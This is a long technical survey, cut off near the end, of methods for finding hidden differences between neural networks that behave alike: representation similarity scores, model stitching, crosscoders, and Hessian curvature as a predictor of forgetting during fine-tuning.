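The trained skull networks of Kumar and colleagues differ in their internal representations in a way that anyone can see. The researchers call one kind a *unified factored representation*, which encodes each regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, once and keeps independent features separate. The other kind, a *fractured entangled representation*, encodes the same regularity several times in disconnected pieces that are mixed up with unrelated features.

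The networks' only inputs are pixel positions, so Kumar and colleagues could draw each hidden unit's activity over the whole input space as an image. The bred network draws the skull using 24 distinct patterns, while the gradient-trained copy uses far more than it needs. The researchers saw the same contrast in two other pictures and in networks that used only ReLU units.

The researchers suspect that large language models have the same problem, but their evidence is thin. In one example, GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests the model did not have one general mechanism for adding, but the evidence comes from its outputs, not its internal representations, and later models have lost many such quirks. The skull comparison is also limited.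 Each network learns one image, every pixel is a training example, and the researchers judged mainly by eye how fractured each network was. The networks also got their weights through very different processes, so the comparison cannot isolate which part of the breeding process produced the tidier result.

Gradient descent can produce more regular hidden layers when the loss rewards them. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder to compress and then reconstruct another network's hidden activity, and penalized the other network for activity that the autoencoder reconstructed poorly. A network trained with this penalty to draw a butterfly produced nearly the same image as one trained without it, but its hidden units followed the butterfly's symmetry more closely. The penalty also let a small transformer learning division modulo 97 reach 99% accuracy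 on unseen problems in about one-twelfth as many training steps.

In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested whether such differences matter when training continues. They built one network for |x| by hand, as the sum of two ReLU units, max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and trained others to compute the same function by gradient descent. They then fine-tuned all the networks on positive inputs only, changing the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back 20 times, and measured the error on negative inputs. The hand-built network forgot much less than the trained networks, but only when the slope changed in five or more small steps. Smaller steps did not help the trained networks. When the new target was a sawtooth curve, which lacks the symmetry of |x|, the hand-built network lost its advantage.

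The bred picture networks behaved similarly. Lehman and Stanley fine-tuned both bred and gradient-trained networks on part of an image, for example to open the skull's mouth, and then trained them back to the original. Over 30 such cycles, the bred networks preserved the rest of the picture better than the gradient-trained ones. When the new target was a skull with an X painted on one side, all the networks forgot a lot.

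Most of these targets came from changing a single weight in the bred network, which might make them easy for it to learn. But that weight was not among those that changed most during fine-tuning, and the bred skull network also did better on targets made with an image editor, although not every edited target worked equally well. In perhaps the most useful control, the researchers added spare units to a bred network, with outgoing weights close to zero. The picture stayed the same, but the more units they added, the more the network forgot. Hidden capacity with almost no effect on the current output can therefore affect later training.

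### What the similarity scores measure

Large models have too many hidden units to inspect one by one, so researchers usually summarize the comparison in a score. They give both networks the same inputs, choose a layer in each, and record each layer's activity in a table with one row per unit and one column per input. They then center each table by subtracting each unit's average from its row. In the definitions below, A and B are the centered tables.

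Linear CKA starts from how similar each network makes every pair of inputs, which it measures with the dot product of their activity. The score is a correlation between the two networks' lists of similarities:

CKA = ‖ABᵀ‖² / (‖AAᵀ‖ · ‖BBᵀ‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Rotating either representation, or multiplying it by a constant, leaves CKA unchanged. The formula gives heavy weight to the strongest principal components (uncorrelated directions of variation, ordered by strength), so a weak component has almost no influence on the score.

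Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of one network's units and a weighted sum of the other's that are as correlated as possible across the inputs. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. Applying an invertible linear map to either network's activations leaves the result unchanged, so the strength of a component doesn't matter. A variant called projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to directions that account for more of the activity.

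Procrustes distance measures the difference that remains after rotating or reflecting one representation to fit the other as closely as possible. If both representations are first scaled to an overall size of 1, the distance also ignores differences in scale, and its square ranges from 0, a perfect match, to 2. Procrustes distance is more sensitive to weak components than CKA is.

The table shows the three scores for the networks from the two-weight example, evaluated on the inputs −1, 0 and 1, and for a representation with two components of strengths 10 and 1.

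| Comparison | CKA | Average CCA | Squared Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (hidden activity ten times larger) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A and C (large silent unit added) | 0.03 | 1 | 1.66 |
| Weak component shrunk from 1 to 0.01 | 0.99995 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Weak component deleted | 0.99995 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

None of the scores distinguishes A from B, although the two networks respond very differently to plain gradient descent. Only CCA shows that everything in A's hidden layer is also present in C's. CKA barely changes when the weak component is lost, which is a problem if the network relies on that component.

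### Do the scores track anything that matters?

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, checked whether similarity scores respond to important changes (sensitivity) and stay steady under unimportant ones (specificity). For specificity, they compared BERT language models that differed only in their random training seed. Projection-weighted CCA gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two such models than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. CKA did better, giving a smaller distance between the two seventh layers than between layers three steps apart in one model. With Procrustes distance, layers in one model had to be four or five steps apart before their distance exceeded that between the two seventh layers.

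For sensitivity, Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from a layer, weakest first, until the score showed a larger difference than a change of seed does. They also trained a simple classifier on what remained, to see how well it could still judge whether a sentence was positive or negative. Its accuracy was 80% with all components present, and guessing would give 50%. In BERT's last layer, the results were:

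| Score | Share of components deleted before the score exceeded the seed baseline | Classifier accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Ding and colleagues say in summary that CKA missed changes outside the top ten principal components, but 3% of this layer's 768 components would be about 23. Either way, a CKA score can be high even when a great deal of usable information has been lost.

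They also asked whether the scores could predict differences in behavior that ordinary tests miss. They took 100 copies of BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned with different seeds to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies performed alike on ordinary examples, but their accuracy on a set of trick questions ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three scores, computed from hidden activity on ordinary examples alone, were related to the gap in trick-question accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.57 for projection-weighted CCA, 0.55 for Procrustes distance and 0.46 for CKA. This is direct evidence that a difference in representation can reveal a behavioral difference that ordinary examples do not show.

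The result did not hold for models trained from scratch with different seeds. On two other sets of unusual questions, no score had a rank correlation above 0.25. For image classifiers tested on corrupted photos, the rank correlations were 0.06 for Procrustes distance and 0.04 for CKA.

CKA can also change a great deal while the function stays the same. If the silent unit in C has activity kx², the output is x for every k, but CKA between A and C falls from 1 at k = 0 to 0.95 at k = 1, 0.32 at k = 3 and 0.03 at k = 10. Silent units can also raise CKA between networks that compute different functions. Suppose one network has a single hidden unit that computes x, another has a single hidden unit that computes x², and each network outputs its unit's activity. On the inputs −1, 0 and 1, their CKA is 0. Adding a silent unit with activity 10x to each network raises it above 0.9999 without changing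 either output.

Braun and colleagues saw the same effect in representational similarity analysis (RSA), a close relative of CKA that also correlates two networks' lists of similarities between inputs. They let two linear networks drift at random through weights that solved their tasks perfectly. Unless both networks stayed among the low-norm solutions, the RSA score varied unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function. For low-norm networks of the same kind, it stayed constant. A low score for two networks that compute the same function may therefore reflect activity that doesn't affect the output, though a single training step can be enough to make that activity affect it.

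ReSi, a benchmark that Klabunde and colleagues published in 2025, is a broader test. It has 14 network architectures trained on seven datasets of text, images and graphs, with ten seeds each. Ten seeds give 45 pairs of models, and two of the benchmark's tests check whether a score ranks these pairs in the same order as their differences in accuracy or in outputs. A value of 1 means that the two rankings agree perfectly. Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, report results for 24 existing measures and four of their own.

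| Measure | BERT, accuracy | BERT, outputs | SmolLM2, accuracy | SmolLM2, outputs | ResNet18, accuracy | VGG19, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.36 | −0.20 |
| Procrustes distance | −0.14 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | −0.33 | −0.32 | – | – | −0.02 | 0.11 |
| AD-CKA | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

AD-CKA, one of the new measures, combines several layers before comparing networks. It links two inputs strongly only if a chain of similar inputs connects them through all the chosen layers, so anything peculiar to one layer has less influence. On Ding and colleagues' two difficult language tests, it raised the best rank correlation from 0.24 to 0.41 on one and from 0.12 to 0.20 on the other.

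No measure did well across the whole benchmark, and most of the image results in the table could be noise. With 45 independent pairs, chance alone would often give correlations of up to about 0.3 in either direction, and these pairs are not independent because some of them share models. AD-CKA worked best with layers spread across the network on the accuracy test, but with the deepest layers on the output test. Someone comparing two new models would not know in advance which behavior would differ, so they would not know which layers to use.

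### Stitching networks together and comparing features

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's internal representations, rather than computing a similarity score. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small added layer, often a linear map, and train only that layer. If the combined network performs about as well as the originals, the early layers supply the information that the later layers need, in a form that a simple map can translate.

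Stitching avoids the problem with silent units. To stitch A's hidden layer to B's output weight, the connecting layer only has to multiply by 10. To stitch it to C's output weights, the connecting layer has to supply x and can supply any value for the silent unit. Both combinations work perfectly, which correctly indicates that the networks currently use the same information. This result is less helpful if the networks will be trained further.

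Successful stitching also doesn't show that two networks compute the same thing. Braun and colleagues tried to predict one linear network's hidden activity from another's with a linear map. How well this worked depended mainly on the kind of solution each network had learned, and much less on whether they computed the same function. A representation that keeps nearly everything about the input can predict almost any other, so early layers with such a representation could stitch well to a network that does a different task. Stitching in the reverse direction may fail, so it makes sense to test both.

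Crosscoders give more detail about what differs. A crosscoder is an additional network that learns one set of features for two models. It takes the activity of both models at one layer, converts it into a long list of features of which only a few are active at a time, and reconstructs each model's activity from that list. Each feature has a separate vector for each model, which is used in the reconstruction. If a feature's vector is long for one model and close to zero for the other, the feature is specific to the first model. A researcher can then read the texts that activate the feature most strongly to work out what it responds to.

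Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, used crosscoders to compare language models before and after they were fine-tuned or had knowledge removed. They passed about 200 million tokens of general text through both versions of a model and trained a crosscoder to learn roughly 100,000 features at layer 14. They had another language model describe the features that had grown stronger or weaker, then sorted the descriptions into subjects. In three models that had knowledge about dangerous weapons removed, this method was 92% to 98% accurate at identifying which school and university subjects the models had become worse at, compared with 47% for random guessing.

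The method did worse on models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code. The paper's introduction gives an accuracy of 50% for these models, but a results table gives 68%. In part of that table, random guessing has a precision of 100%, which suggests that nearly every subject counted as affected and that a method could score well by flagging all of them.

A crosscoder can show, for example, that a change concerns chemistry, whereas CKA gives only a number. But a crosscoder covers one layer at a time, and its features depend on how it is trained. Kassem and colleagues got broad features such as "statistics" when the list of features was short and narrower ones such as "statistical significance" when it was longer. Their crosscoders reproduced over 95% of the variation in activity, but a difference could go unnoticed in the small remainder. A crosscoder would probably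 list C's silent unit as a feature found only in C, without showing that the unit has no effect on the output.

### Do large models converge on the same representations?

If capable models all ended up with the same representations, it would be much safer to treat two models with similar outputs alike. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that as models improve, their representations approach a shared picture of the world, even when some learn from text and others from images. They mainly measured neighbor overlap. For each input, they found the k most similar inputs according to each of two models and counted how many appeared on both lists. The overlap was greater among more capable models.

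Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that much of the apparent convergence comes from how the scores work. Wider layers get higher scores even when the representations have nothing in common. For linear CKA, two layers of random noise, each with p units and tested on n inputs, have an expected score of roughly p/(p + n). With 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.5 for layers of 1,000 units and 0.8 for layers of 4,000. Depth can also inflate scores, because studies often report the best score among all pairs of layers, and the number of pairs rises from 144 for two 12-layer models to 2,304 for two 48-layer models.

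To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues compared each score with the scores that appear when the models' inputs don't really correspond. After this correction, scores based on the overall arrangement of inputs mostly stopped rising with model size, but neighbor overlap between models kept rising. They therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are neighbors but not on the distances between them. They present this as a refinement of the original idea and point out that similarity scores have no true scale against which to prove convergence.

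Neighbor overlap also has a weakness, which is that the score can depend on the number of inputs. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes a finding by Koepke and colleagues that the overlap between vision and language models falls sharply on larger sets of inputs if the number of neighbors, k, stays fixed, but remains stable if k grows in proportion. With k fixed at 10, the neighbors are the closest 1% of 1,000 inputs but the closest 0.01% of 100,000. The models seem to agree roughly on which inputs are near each other, but much less on which are nearest.

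Comparisons among language models support the same conclusion. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) compared 16 models from several families, including GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Mistral. They used a version of RSA that can give more weight to nearby inputs. The average correlation between models was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but it fell to about 0.31 for the closest 20% of neighbors and about 0.10 for the closest 0.5%. Some of this drop may be unavoidable, since close neighbors are all at similar distances and a little noise can reorder them.

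This result is compatible with that of Gröger and colleagues, who found convergence in neighborhoods but not in the overall arrangement. They tested whether agreement grows with model size, while Wu and Khosla measured how strong it is within a given pair. Agreement about close neighbors can be weak even if it increases as models get larger.

Wu and Khosla also tested which features of sentences the broad agreement depends on. They gave one model the original sentences, gave the other a mixture of original and altered ones, and measured how far the correlation fell. Changing negation, such as by replacing "nobody" with "a person", reduced it from 0.43 to 0.18, and scrambling the words reduced it from 0.47 to 0.22. But swapping who did what to whom, as in "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", made almost no difference, so two models could treat such a pair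 of sentences quite differently and still receive nearly the same score. When both models were given lists of meaningless invented words, the correlation was still 0.31.

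## What does the curvature of the loss reveal?

Similarity scores compare two networks while their weights stay fixed. Curvature describes how fast the loss rises when the weights move, so it relates more directly to fine-tuning and compression. If the gradient is close to zero, as it usually is near the end of training, a small step in weight space raises the loss by about

½ × (length of the step)² × (curvature in the direction of the step)

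*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to forgetting, the rise in a language model's loss on its original data after fine-tuning on new data. If the curvature is 100, a step of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5, and a step twice as long raises it by 2. The formula becomes inaccurate when a step is long enough for the curvature to change along it.

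The eigenvectors of the Hessian are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along one of them. The full list of eigenvalues is the Hessian spectrum. Researchers often summarize the spectrum with the largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the sharpest direction, or with the trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues.

Neither number determines how much a network forgets, because the curvature in any direction is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. If 1% of the squared length of a fine-tuning step lies along a direction with curvature 100 and the rest lies along flat directions, the curvature along the step is only 1. Two networks with the same largest eigenvalue can therefore forget at very different rates.

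### Estimating the spectrum without the matrix

A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, far too many to store, but multiplying the Hessian by one chosen direction requires only gradients. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, compute the gradient twice, once with the weights moved a small distance ε along the direction and once with them moved ε the opposite way. The difference between the two gradients, divided by 2ε, approximates the Hessian-vector product, which measures how the gradient changes along that direction.

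The estimate is inaccurate if ε is too large or too small. For example, a single weight w with loss w⁴ has curvature 12 at w = 1. A step of ε = 1 gives an estimate of 16, because the curvature changes so much over that distance. On a computer that keeps three significant digits, a step of 0.1 gives 12.0, but a step of 0.001 gives 10, because the two gradients, 4.01 and 3.99, are so close that rounding distorts their difference.

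Granziol and Juarev balance these two errors to derive a best step of about 0.001 to 0.01 for 32-bit numbers and about 0.1 for bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. The typical error is around 0.00001 for 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for bfloat16. When they tried different steps on Pythia-160M, a small language model, a few large eigenvalues stood out clearly for steps between 0.0001 and 0.001. These outliers disappeared at 0.00001 and at 0.01, and the spectrum resembled that of a random matrix. A spectrum without outliers may therefore result from a badly chosen step rather than from the network itself.

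The Lanczos recurrence estimates the Hessian's eigenvalues from a series of Hessian-vector products. It starts from a random direction of length 1, multiplies it by the Hessian, subtracts the part of the result that lies along the starting direction, and rescales the remainder to length 1. This gives a second direction, perpendicular to the first. Each later step multiplies the newest direction by the Hessian and subtracts the parts along the last two directions. In exact arithmetic, this is enough to make each direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

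After m steps, the numbers computed along the way form a small m-by-m matrix. Its eigenvalues, called Ritz values, approximate the Hessian's largest and smallest eigenvalues first. Stochastic Lanczos quadrature estimates the whole spectrum by giving each Ritz value a share, which is the square of the first entry of the corresponding eigenvector of the small matrix. The shares add up to 1. Because the starting direction is random, each share estimates the fraction of the Hessian's eigenvalues that lie near that Ritz value. In a model with a million weights, a share of 0.001 represents about 1,000 eigenvalues.

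More steps reveal smaller eigenvalues. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest one. By this rule, ten steps resolve eigenvalues down to 1% of the largest, and 1,200 steps resolve them down to less than a millionth of it.

### False duplicate eigenvalues

Rounding errors gradually make the Lanczos directions less perpendicular to one another. After the recurrence has found the largest eigenvalue, these errors reintroduce a small component along its direction, and the recurrence finds the same eigenvalue again. The duplicates, called ghost eigenvalues, make one sharp direction look like several.

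In *HessFormer*, Granziol (2025) ran the recurrence on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with and without a correction for this. The two spectra had similar overall shapes, but the uncorrected one already had several ghosts after 25 steps. Granziol recommends fewer than 20 steps without the correction, and often uses 10. Some ghosts are easy to recognize because their share is far too small. One had a share of about 10⁻²⁷, while a single real eigenvalue in a model of that size should have around 10⁻⁹.

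The correction is to store every earlier direction and subtract the part of each new one that lies along any of them. This takes a lot of memory because each direction is as large as the model. Meterez and colleagues found that the plain recurrence lost accuracy after about 100 steps at any numerical precision, so they stored all 1,200 directions for a model with 150 million parameters. The directions took up about 750 gigabytes across 16 H100 chips. Doing the same for a 120-billion-parameter model would take more than 500 terabytes.

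Researchers disagree about whether 16-bit numbers are precise enough to store the directions. Granziol and Juarev saw only minimal differences between bfloat16 and 32-bit storage, while Meterez and colleagues lost accuracy with another 16-bit format. The number of steps is a likely reason for the disagreement. Meterez and colleagues say that earlier work on large language models used only 10 to 20 steps, too few to resolve the small eigenvalues well.

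### Spectra of very large models

Developers split large models across many chips, and the usual software makes exact second derivatives difficult to compute. Granziol and Juarev's method avoids this problem because each chip can shift its own part of the weights and then run an ordinary gradient calculation. One Hessian-vector product took 12.4 seconds for a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters on one chip, and 2.2 seconds on eight. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, a product took 9.4 seconds on eight chips and 5.2 on 16. In a separate comparison on the 32-billion-parameter model, HessFormer took 90 seconds and the new method took 22, even though it processed more text at a time. The Lanczos calculations added less than 2% to the time.

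Granziol and Juarev also estimated the spectrum of OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model. They describe this as the first such estimate for a language model of around 100 billion parameters. They used Wikipedia text cut into sequences of 64 tokens and took ten Lanczos steps, without correcting for ghosts. By the rule of thumb above, ten steps reveal little about eigenvalues smaller than 1% of the largest.

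The spectrum included very large negative eigenvalues, which a true minimum would not have. The loss therefore curves downward in some directions, so the model could still improve on this text. Granziol and Juarev take this as a sign that the model has not memorized the text, but they call the plot only indicative because OpenAI has not published the training data.

Granziol's earlier results show how much the choice of text matters. For a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, using a larger sample removed the negative eigenvalues when the text came from the model's own training data, but not when it came from Wikipedia, which Granziol treats as outside the training data. The Hessian therefore depends on both the network and the dataset, and two models' spectra can differ simply because one model trained on the test text and the other did not.

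Researchers often avoid the full Hessian by assuming it is block-diagonal, which means ignoring how a change in one layer affects the gradient in another. Popular quantization methods such as GPTQ rely on a version of this assumption. Granziol and Juarev tested it by multiplying the Hessian by a random direction, then repeating this for one layer at a time with the direction set to zero in all the other layers. If the assumption held, the two results would agree within each layer.

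They did not agree. For the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average relative error was 0.94, about as bad as replacing the product with zero. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.31. For a 1.3-billion-parameter coding model during fine-tuning, the error was 1.21 and the cosine similarity 0.004.

Numerical noise may explain part of the second result. The full product includes the layer's own contribution, so with exact arithmetic the cosine for a random direction should usually be clearly above zero. The test is also hard to pass, because a random direction spreads over all the layers and many small effects between them add up. Still, the Qwen result alone is a good reason not to compare two models by adding up curvatures measured separately in each layer.

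### The rescaling argument

Most research on curvature is about whether it explains generalization, meaning performance on new data of the same kind as the training data. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed in the 1990s that flat minima generalize better, and Keskar and colleagues revived the idea in 2017. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) replied in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that a network's sharpness can be changed at will without changing what it computes.

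Their argument uses the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks. If we multiply the first layer's weights by α and divide the second layer's by α, the second derivatives within the first layer shrink by a factor of α², and those within the second layer grow by the same factor. If the first layer contributes 3 to the trace and the second contributes 5, setting α = 10 raises the trace from 8 to 500.03. Dinh and colleagues prove that rescaling can also make the largest eigenvalue exceed any chosen number, as long as the original Hessian is not zero. The rescaled network generalizes exactly as well as before, so high curvature alone cannot make a network generalize badly.

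A large gap in sharpness between two networks may therefore come only from the scale of their layers, as it did for A and B in the two-weight example.

But rescaling can flatten a network only up to a limit. In the example, the trace is 3/α² + 5α², which is never less than 2√15, or about 7.75, so the original value of 8 was already close to the minimum. If we first rescale each of two networks to make its trace as small as possible, rescaling cannot explain any difference that remains. This is similar to balancing paired weights before measuring, which made the rescaled copies in Kim's pruning audits agree.

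### Measures that rescaling does not change

One reply to Dinh and colleagues is to include the scale of the weights in the measure. In *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019) multiply a layer's largest eigenvalue, or its trace, by the sum of its squared weights. Multiplying the layer by λ multiplies the sum of squares by λ² and divides the curvature by λ², so the product stays the same. In the two-weight example, the product is 1 for both layers of both networks.

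Petzka and colleagues tested this on a small image classifier. They trained it with four kinds of starting weights and four batch sizes (the number of examples per training step), nine times each. For the last hidden layer, the trace version of their measure correlated at 0.91 with the gap between training and test error. They then rescaled the layers of every network by random factors between 5 and 25. Their measure did not change, but measures based on the Hessian alone became almost useless for predicting the gap.

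The basic version still changes if we rescale individual units rather than whole layers, but Petzka and colleagues also define a version that doesn't. Both versions measure one layer or unit at a time, so they leave out the interactions between layers that Granziol and Juarev found to be large.

Another reply is to measure the shape of the spectrum rather than its size. In *Rényi Sharpness*, Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025) divide each eigenvalue in a layer by the sum of them all and compute how even the resulting fractions are. They count a more uneven spectrum as sharper. Eigenvalues of 4, 4, 4 and 4 are perfectly even, and 16, 0, 0 and 0 are as uneven as possible, although both sets have a trace of 16. Multiplying every eigenvalue by 100 changes neither result.

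In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, this measure predicted the generalization gap better than the alternatives. But the networks were small image classifiers, and the main plots use whichever value of the measure's adjustable parameter gave the highest correlation. The measure also works only layer by layer, because rescaling changes the relative sizes of eigenvalues from different layers.

In language models, the shape of the whole spectrum may not distinguish networks well. Meterez and colleagues trained a small language model with three very different batch sizes. The spectra fell off at the same rate over a wide range of small eigenvalues, where they differed only by a constant factor.

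Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, trace the problem to an unstated choice of metric, the rule for measuring distance between settings of the weights. Suppose the loss has curvature 8 along one weight, and we describe that weight by a new number twice as large. A unit step in the new number is half a unit in the old one, so the curvature falls to 2. The squared length of a unit step, measured in the old units, falls from 1 to ¼. The curvature divided by the squared length is 8 either way. With many weights, the same correction multiplies the Hessian by the inverse of the metric, and the eigenvalues of the result don't depend on the coordinates.

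However, this does not fully answer Dinh and colleagues. Kristiadi and colleagues consider two descriptions of the same weights, whereas rescaling changes the weights themselves. They leave such symmetries for later work. The theory also does not determine which metric to use. If the metric treats a step of 0.1 in any weight as equally long everywhere, network B in the two-weight example is still about 50 times sharper than A. If it measures each step as a fraction of the weight's current size, the largest eigenvalue is 2 for both networks.

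### Why the scale of the weights can still matter

Networks A and B compute the same function but respond very differently to a step of plain gradient descent, so a measure that ignores scale can be wrong for predicting fine-tuning. In general, rescaling divides the first layer's gradient by α and multiplies the second layer's by α, as Dinh and colleagues proved. Kristiadi and colleagues note that the usual path of gradient descent also depends on the coordinates.

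Curvature also limits the learning rate, which scales each gradient step. If the loss is a parabola with curvature λ, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. When ηλ is greater than 2, each step lands on the other side of the minimum and farther away. The learning rate must therefore stay below 2/λ, which is 1 for network A and about 0.02 for B. Training both at a rate of 0.1 could work well for A but make B unstable.

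Language models are often trained close to such a limit. Meterez and colleagues took checkpoints from their training runs, replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation, and continued training with learning rates and batch sizes from a quarter to four times the original values. For most of the original training, the settings were within a factor of two of values that made the loss diverge.

The largest eigenvalue explained the limit only at the largest batch size, 1,024 sequences of text. At batch sizes of 1 and 64, the limit came mainly from noise in the gradients and depended on the learning rate divided by the batch size. Meterez and colleagues also used a version of the curvature that accounts for how Adam rescales each weight's step. So comparing two models' raw Hessians can give the wrong answer about which is more sensitive when fine-tuned with Adam.

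### Does sharpness predict performance on new data?

Dinh and colleagues' rescaled networks are artificial, and ordinary training might not produce them. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) makes this objection and calls such examples pathological. It cites a large experiment in which Jiang and colleagues tested more than 40 measures and found that those based on sharpness predicted generalization best.

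Later results were less favorable. Zhang and colleagues list several, including a 2023 study in which Andriushchenko and colleagues found no strong correlation between flatness and generalization in a range of modern networks. The same year, Kaur and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue does not always predict generalization even after standard training, and Wen and colleagues showed that some of the flattest possible networks fail to generalize.

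This dispute matters less for latent differences than it might seem, because generalization is a property of the current function and a tester can measure it directly with new examples. Curvature is more useful if it predicts how two networks that do equally well now will differ after their weights change.

### Equal pre-training loss, unequal transfer

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) looked for such differences in language models. Developers often compare models by their loss at the end of pre-training, the long first stage of training on general text. But nobody knows the lowest possible loss on real text, so it is hard to tell whether two models have learned the text equally well.

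Liu and colleagues therefore generated text from sources, including a random grammar, for which they could calculate the correct probabilities. They trained models to fill in missing words, including a 235-million-parameter model with ordinary training. They gave another model with the same architecture an extra training objective meant to damage its performance on later tasks without raising its pre-training loss.

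They then froze the models and trained a linear classifier on their internal representations to identify parts of each sentence's grammatical structure. For another comparison, they gave the classifier the correct word probabilities instead of a model's representations.

| Source of the representation | Pre-training loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
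| Training meant to damage transfer | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Correct probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lowest possible loss was 3.196, so the average KL divergence between each model's predictions and the correct probabilities was only about 0.01. The two models therefore gave nearly the same outputs, but one was almost seven percentage points better on both tasks. The experiment also shows that someone can produce such a difference on purpose.

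The better model had the flatter loss. On a third task, the ordinary model had an accuracy of 55.7% and a Hessian trace of 8.0, while the damaged one had 50.2% and 19.3. When Liu and colleagues continued ordinary training after the loss had stopped falling, the trace kept decreasing, and accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points on the grammar data and by 4.0 on data from a second source. Among models with nearly the same loss, larger ones also had lower traces and higher accuracy.

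Their explanation is that gradients from individual batches stay noisy even at the lowest possible loss, because the next word is never fully predictable. They prove that, for plain gradient descent with a small learning rate, this noise slowly moves the weights toward a lower trace while the loss stays at its minimum. They also analyze a one-layer transformer that fills in missing brackets. It can do this by counting brackets or by memorizing sentences with random features. The flattest solution counts brackets, and it also transfers to a related task.

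Low curvature did not necessarily cause the better transfer. Rescaling some of the better model's inner weights would raise its trace without changing its final representation, so the linear classifier would do just as well. In these experiments, the trace is better understood as a sign of which solution training found. Liu and colleagues also used simplified text, because reaching the lowest possible loss on real text would have taken too much computation.

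### Predicting what a model will forget

More recently, researchers have studied whether flatter models change less under fine-tuning. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) found a clear correlation between curvature and forgetting across different network sizes and kinds of training. This agrees with earlier results by Mirzadeh and colleagues, who derived a limit on forgetting that is proportional to the curvature.

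Watts and colleagues tested the idea by training models to reach flatter regions of the loss, mainly with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This steers training away from narrow valleys but roughly doubles the computation required. They compared these models with similar ones trained with AdamW, a standard version of Adam.

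The researchers pre-trained models with 20 to 150 million parameters and fine-tuned them on five datasets at many learning rates. Because a model can avoid forgetting by learning little, they compared models that had learned the new data equally well. In the main setting, with 60 million parameters and 192 billion tokens of pre-training text, fine-tuning on computer code raised the pre-training loss by about 0.5 for the AdamW model and 0.1 for the SAM model.

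The SAM model's loss before fine-tuning was similar to the AdamW model's or slightly worse, so Watts and colleagues also compared checkpoints with the same pre-training loss. The SAM models still forgot less. On three of the datasets, further pre-training eventually made the AdamW models more fragile even as their pre-training loss improved. This did not happen with SAM. A tester who looked only at pre-training loss would have chosen the more fragile model.

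The benefit also appeared in a larger model. Watts and colleagues took OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on 50 billion more with either SAM or AdamW. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems, the SAM version had lost 31% less of its performance on general benchmarks than the AdamW version. It also lost 40% less when the weights were rounded to 4 bits.

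This is the best evidence here that equally good models can respond differently to fine-tuning because of how they were trained, and that training for flatness helps. It is weaker evidence that a sharpness score can predict the difference. SAM may change other things besides the curvature, and the models had equal average losses, which is a much looser match than nearly equal outputs. Watts and colleagues also warn that reducing curvature in general does not necessarily reduce it in the direction that fine-tuning takes.

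*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that even the Fisher matrix, a common substitute for the Hessian, takes too much computation and memory to estimate and store in full for large language models. But after a trial fine-tuning run, one Hessian-vector product gives the original model's curvature along the line between the original and fine-tuned weights. This is the curvature in the forgetting formula, and computing it takes about as long as two gradient calculations.

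### How far the quadratic approximation holds

The forgetting formula treats the loss as quadratic, which assumes that the curvature stays the same as the weights move. Meterez and colleagues tested how long this assumption remains accurate during pre-training. They trained a 150-million-parameter language model on 3 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint after every tenth of the run. From each checkpoint, they trained for another tenth using a quadratic approximation of the loss, then evaluated the resulting weights on the real loss.

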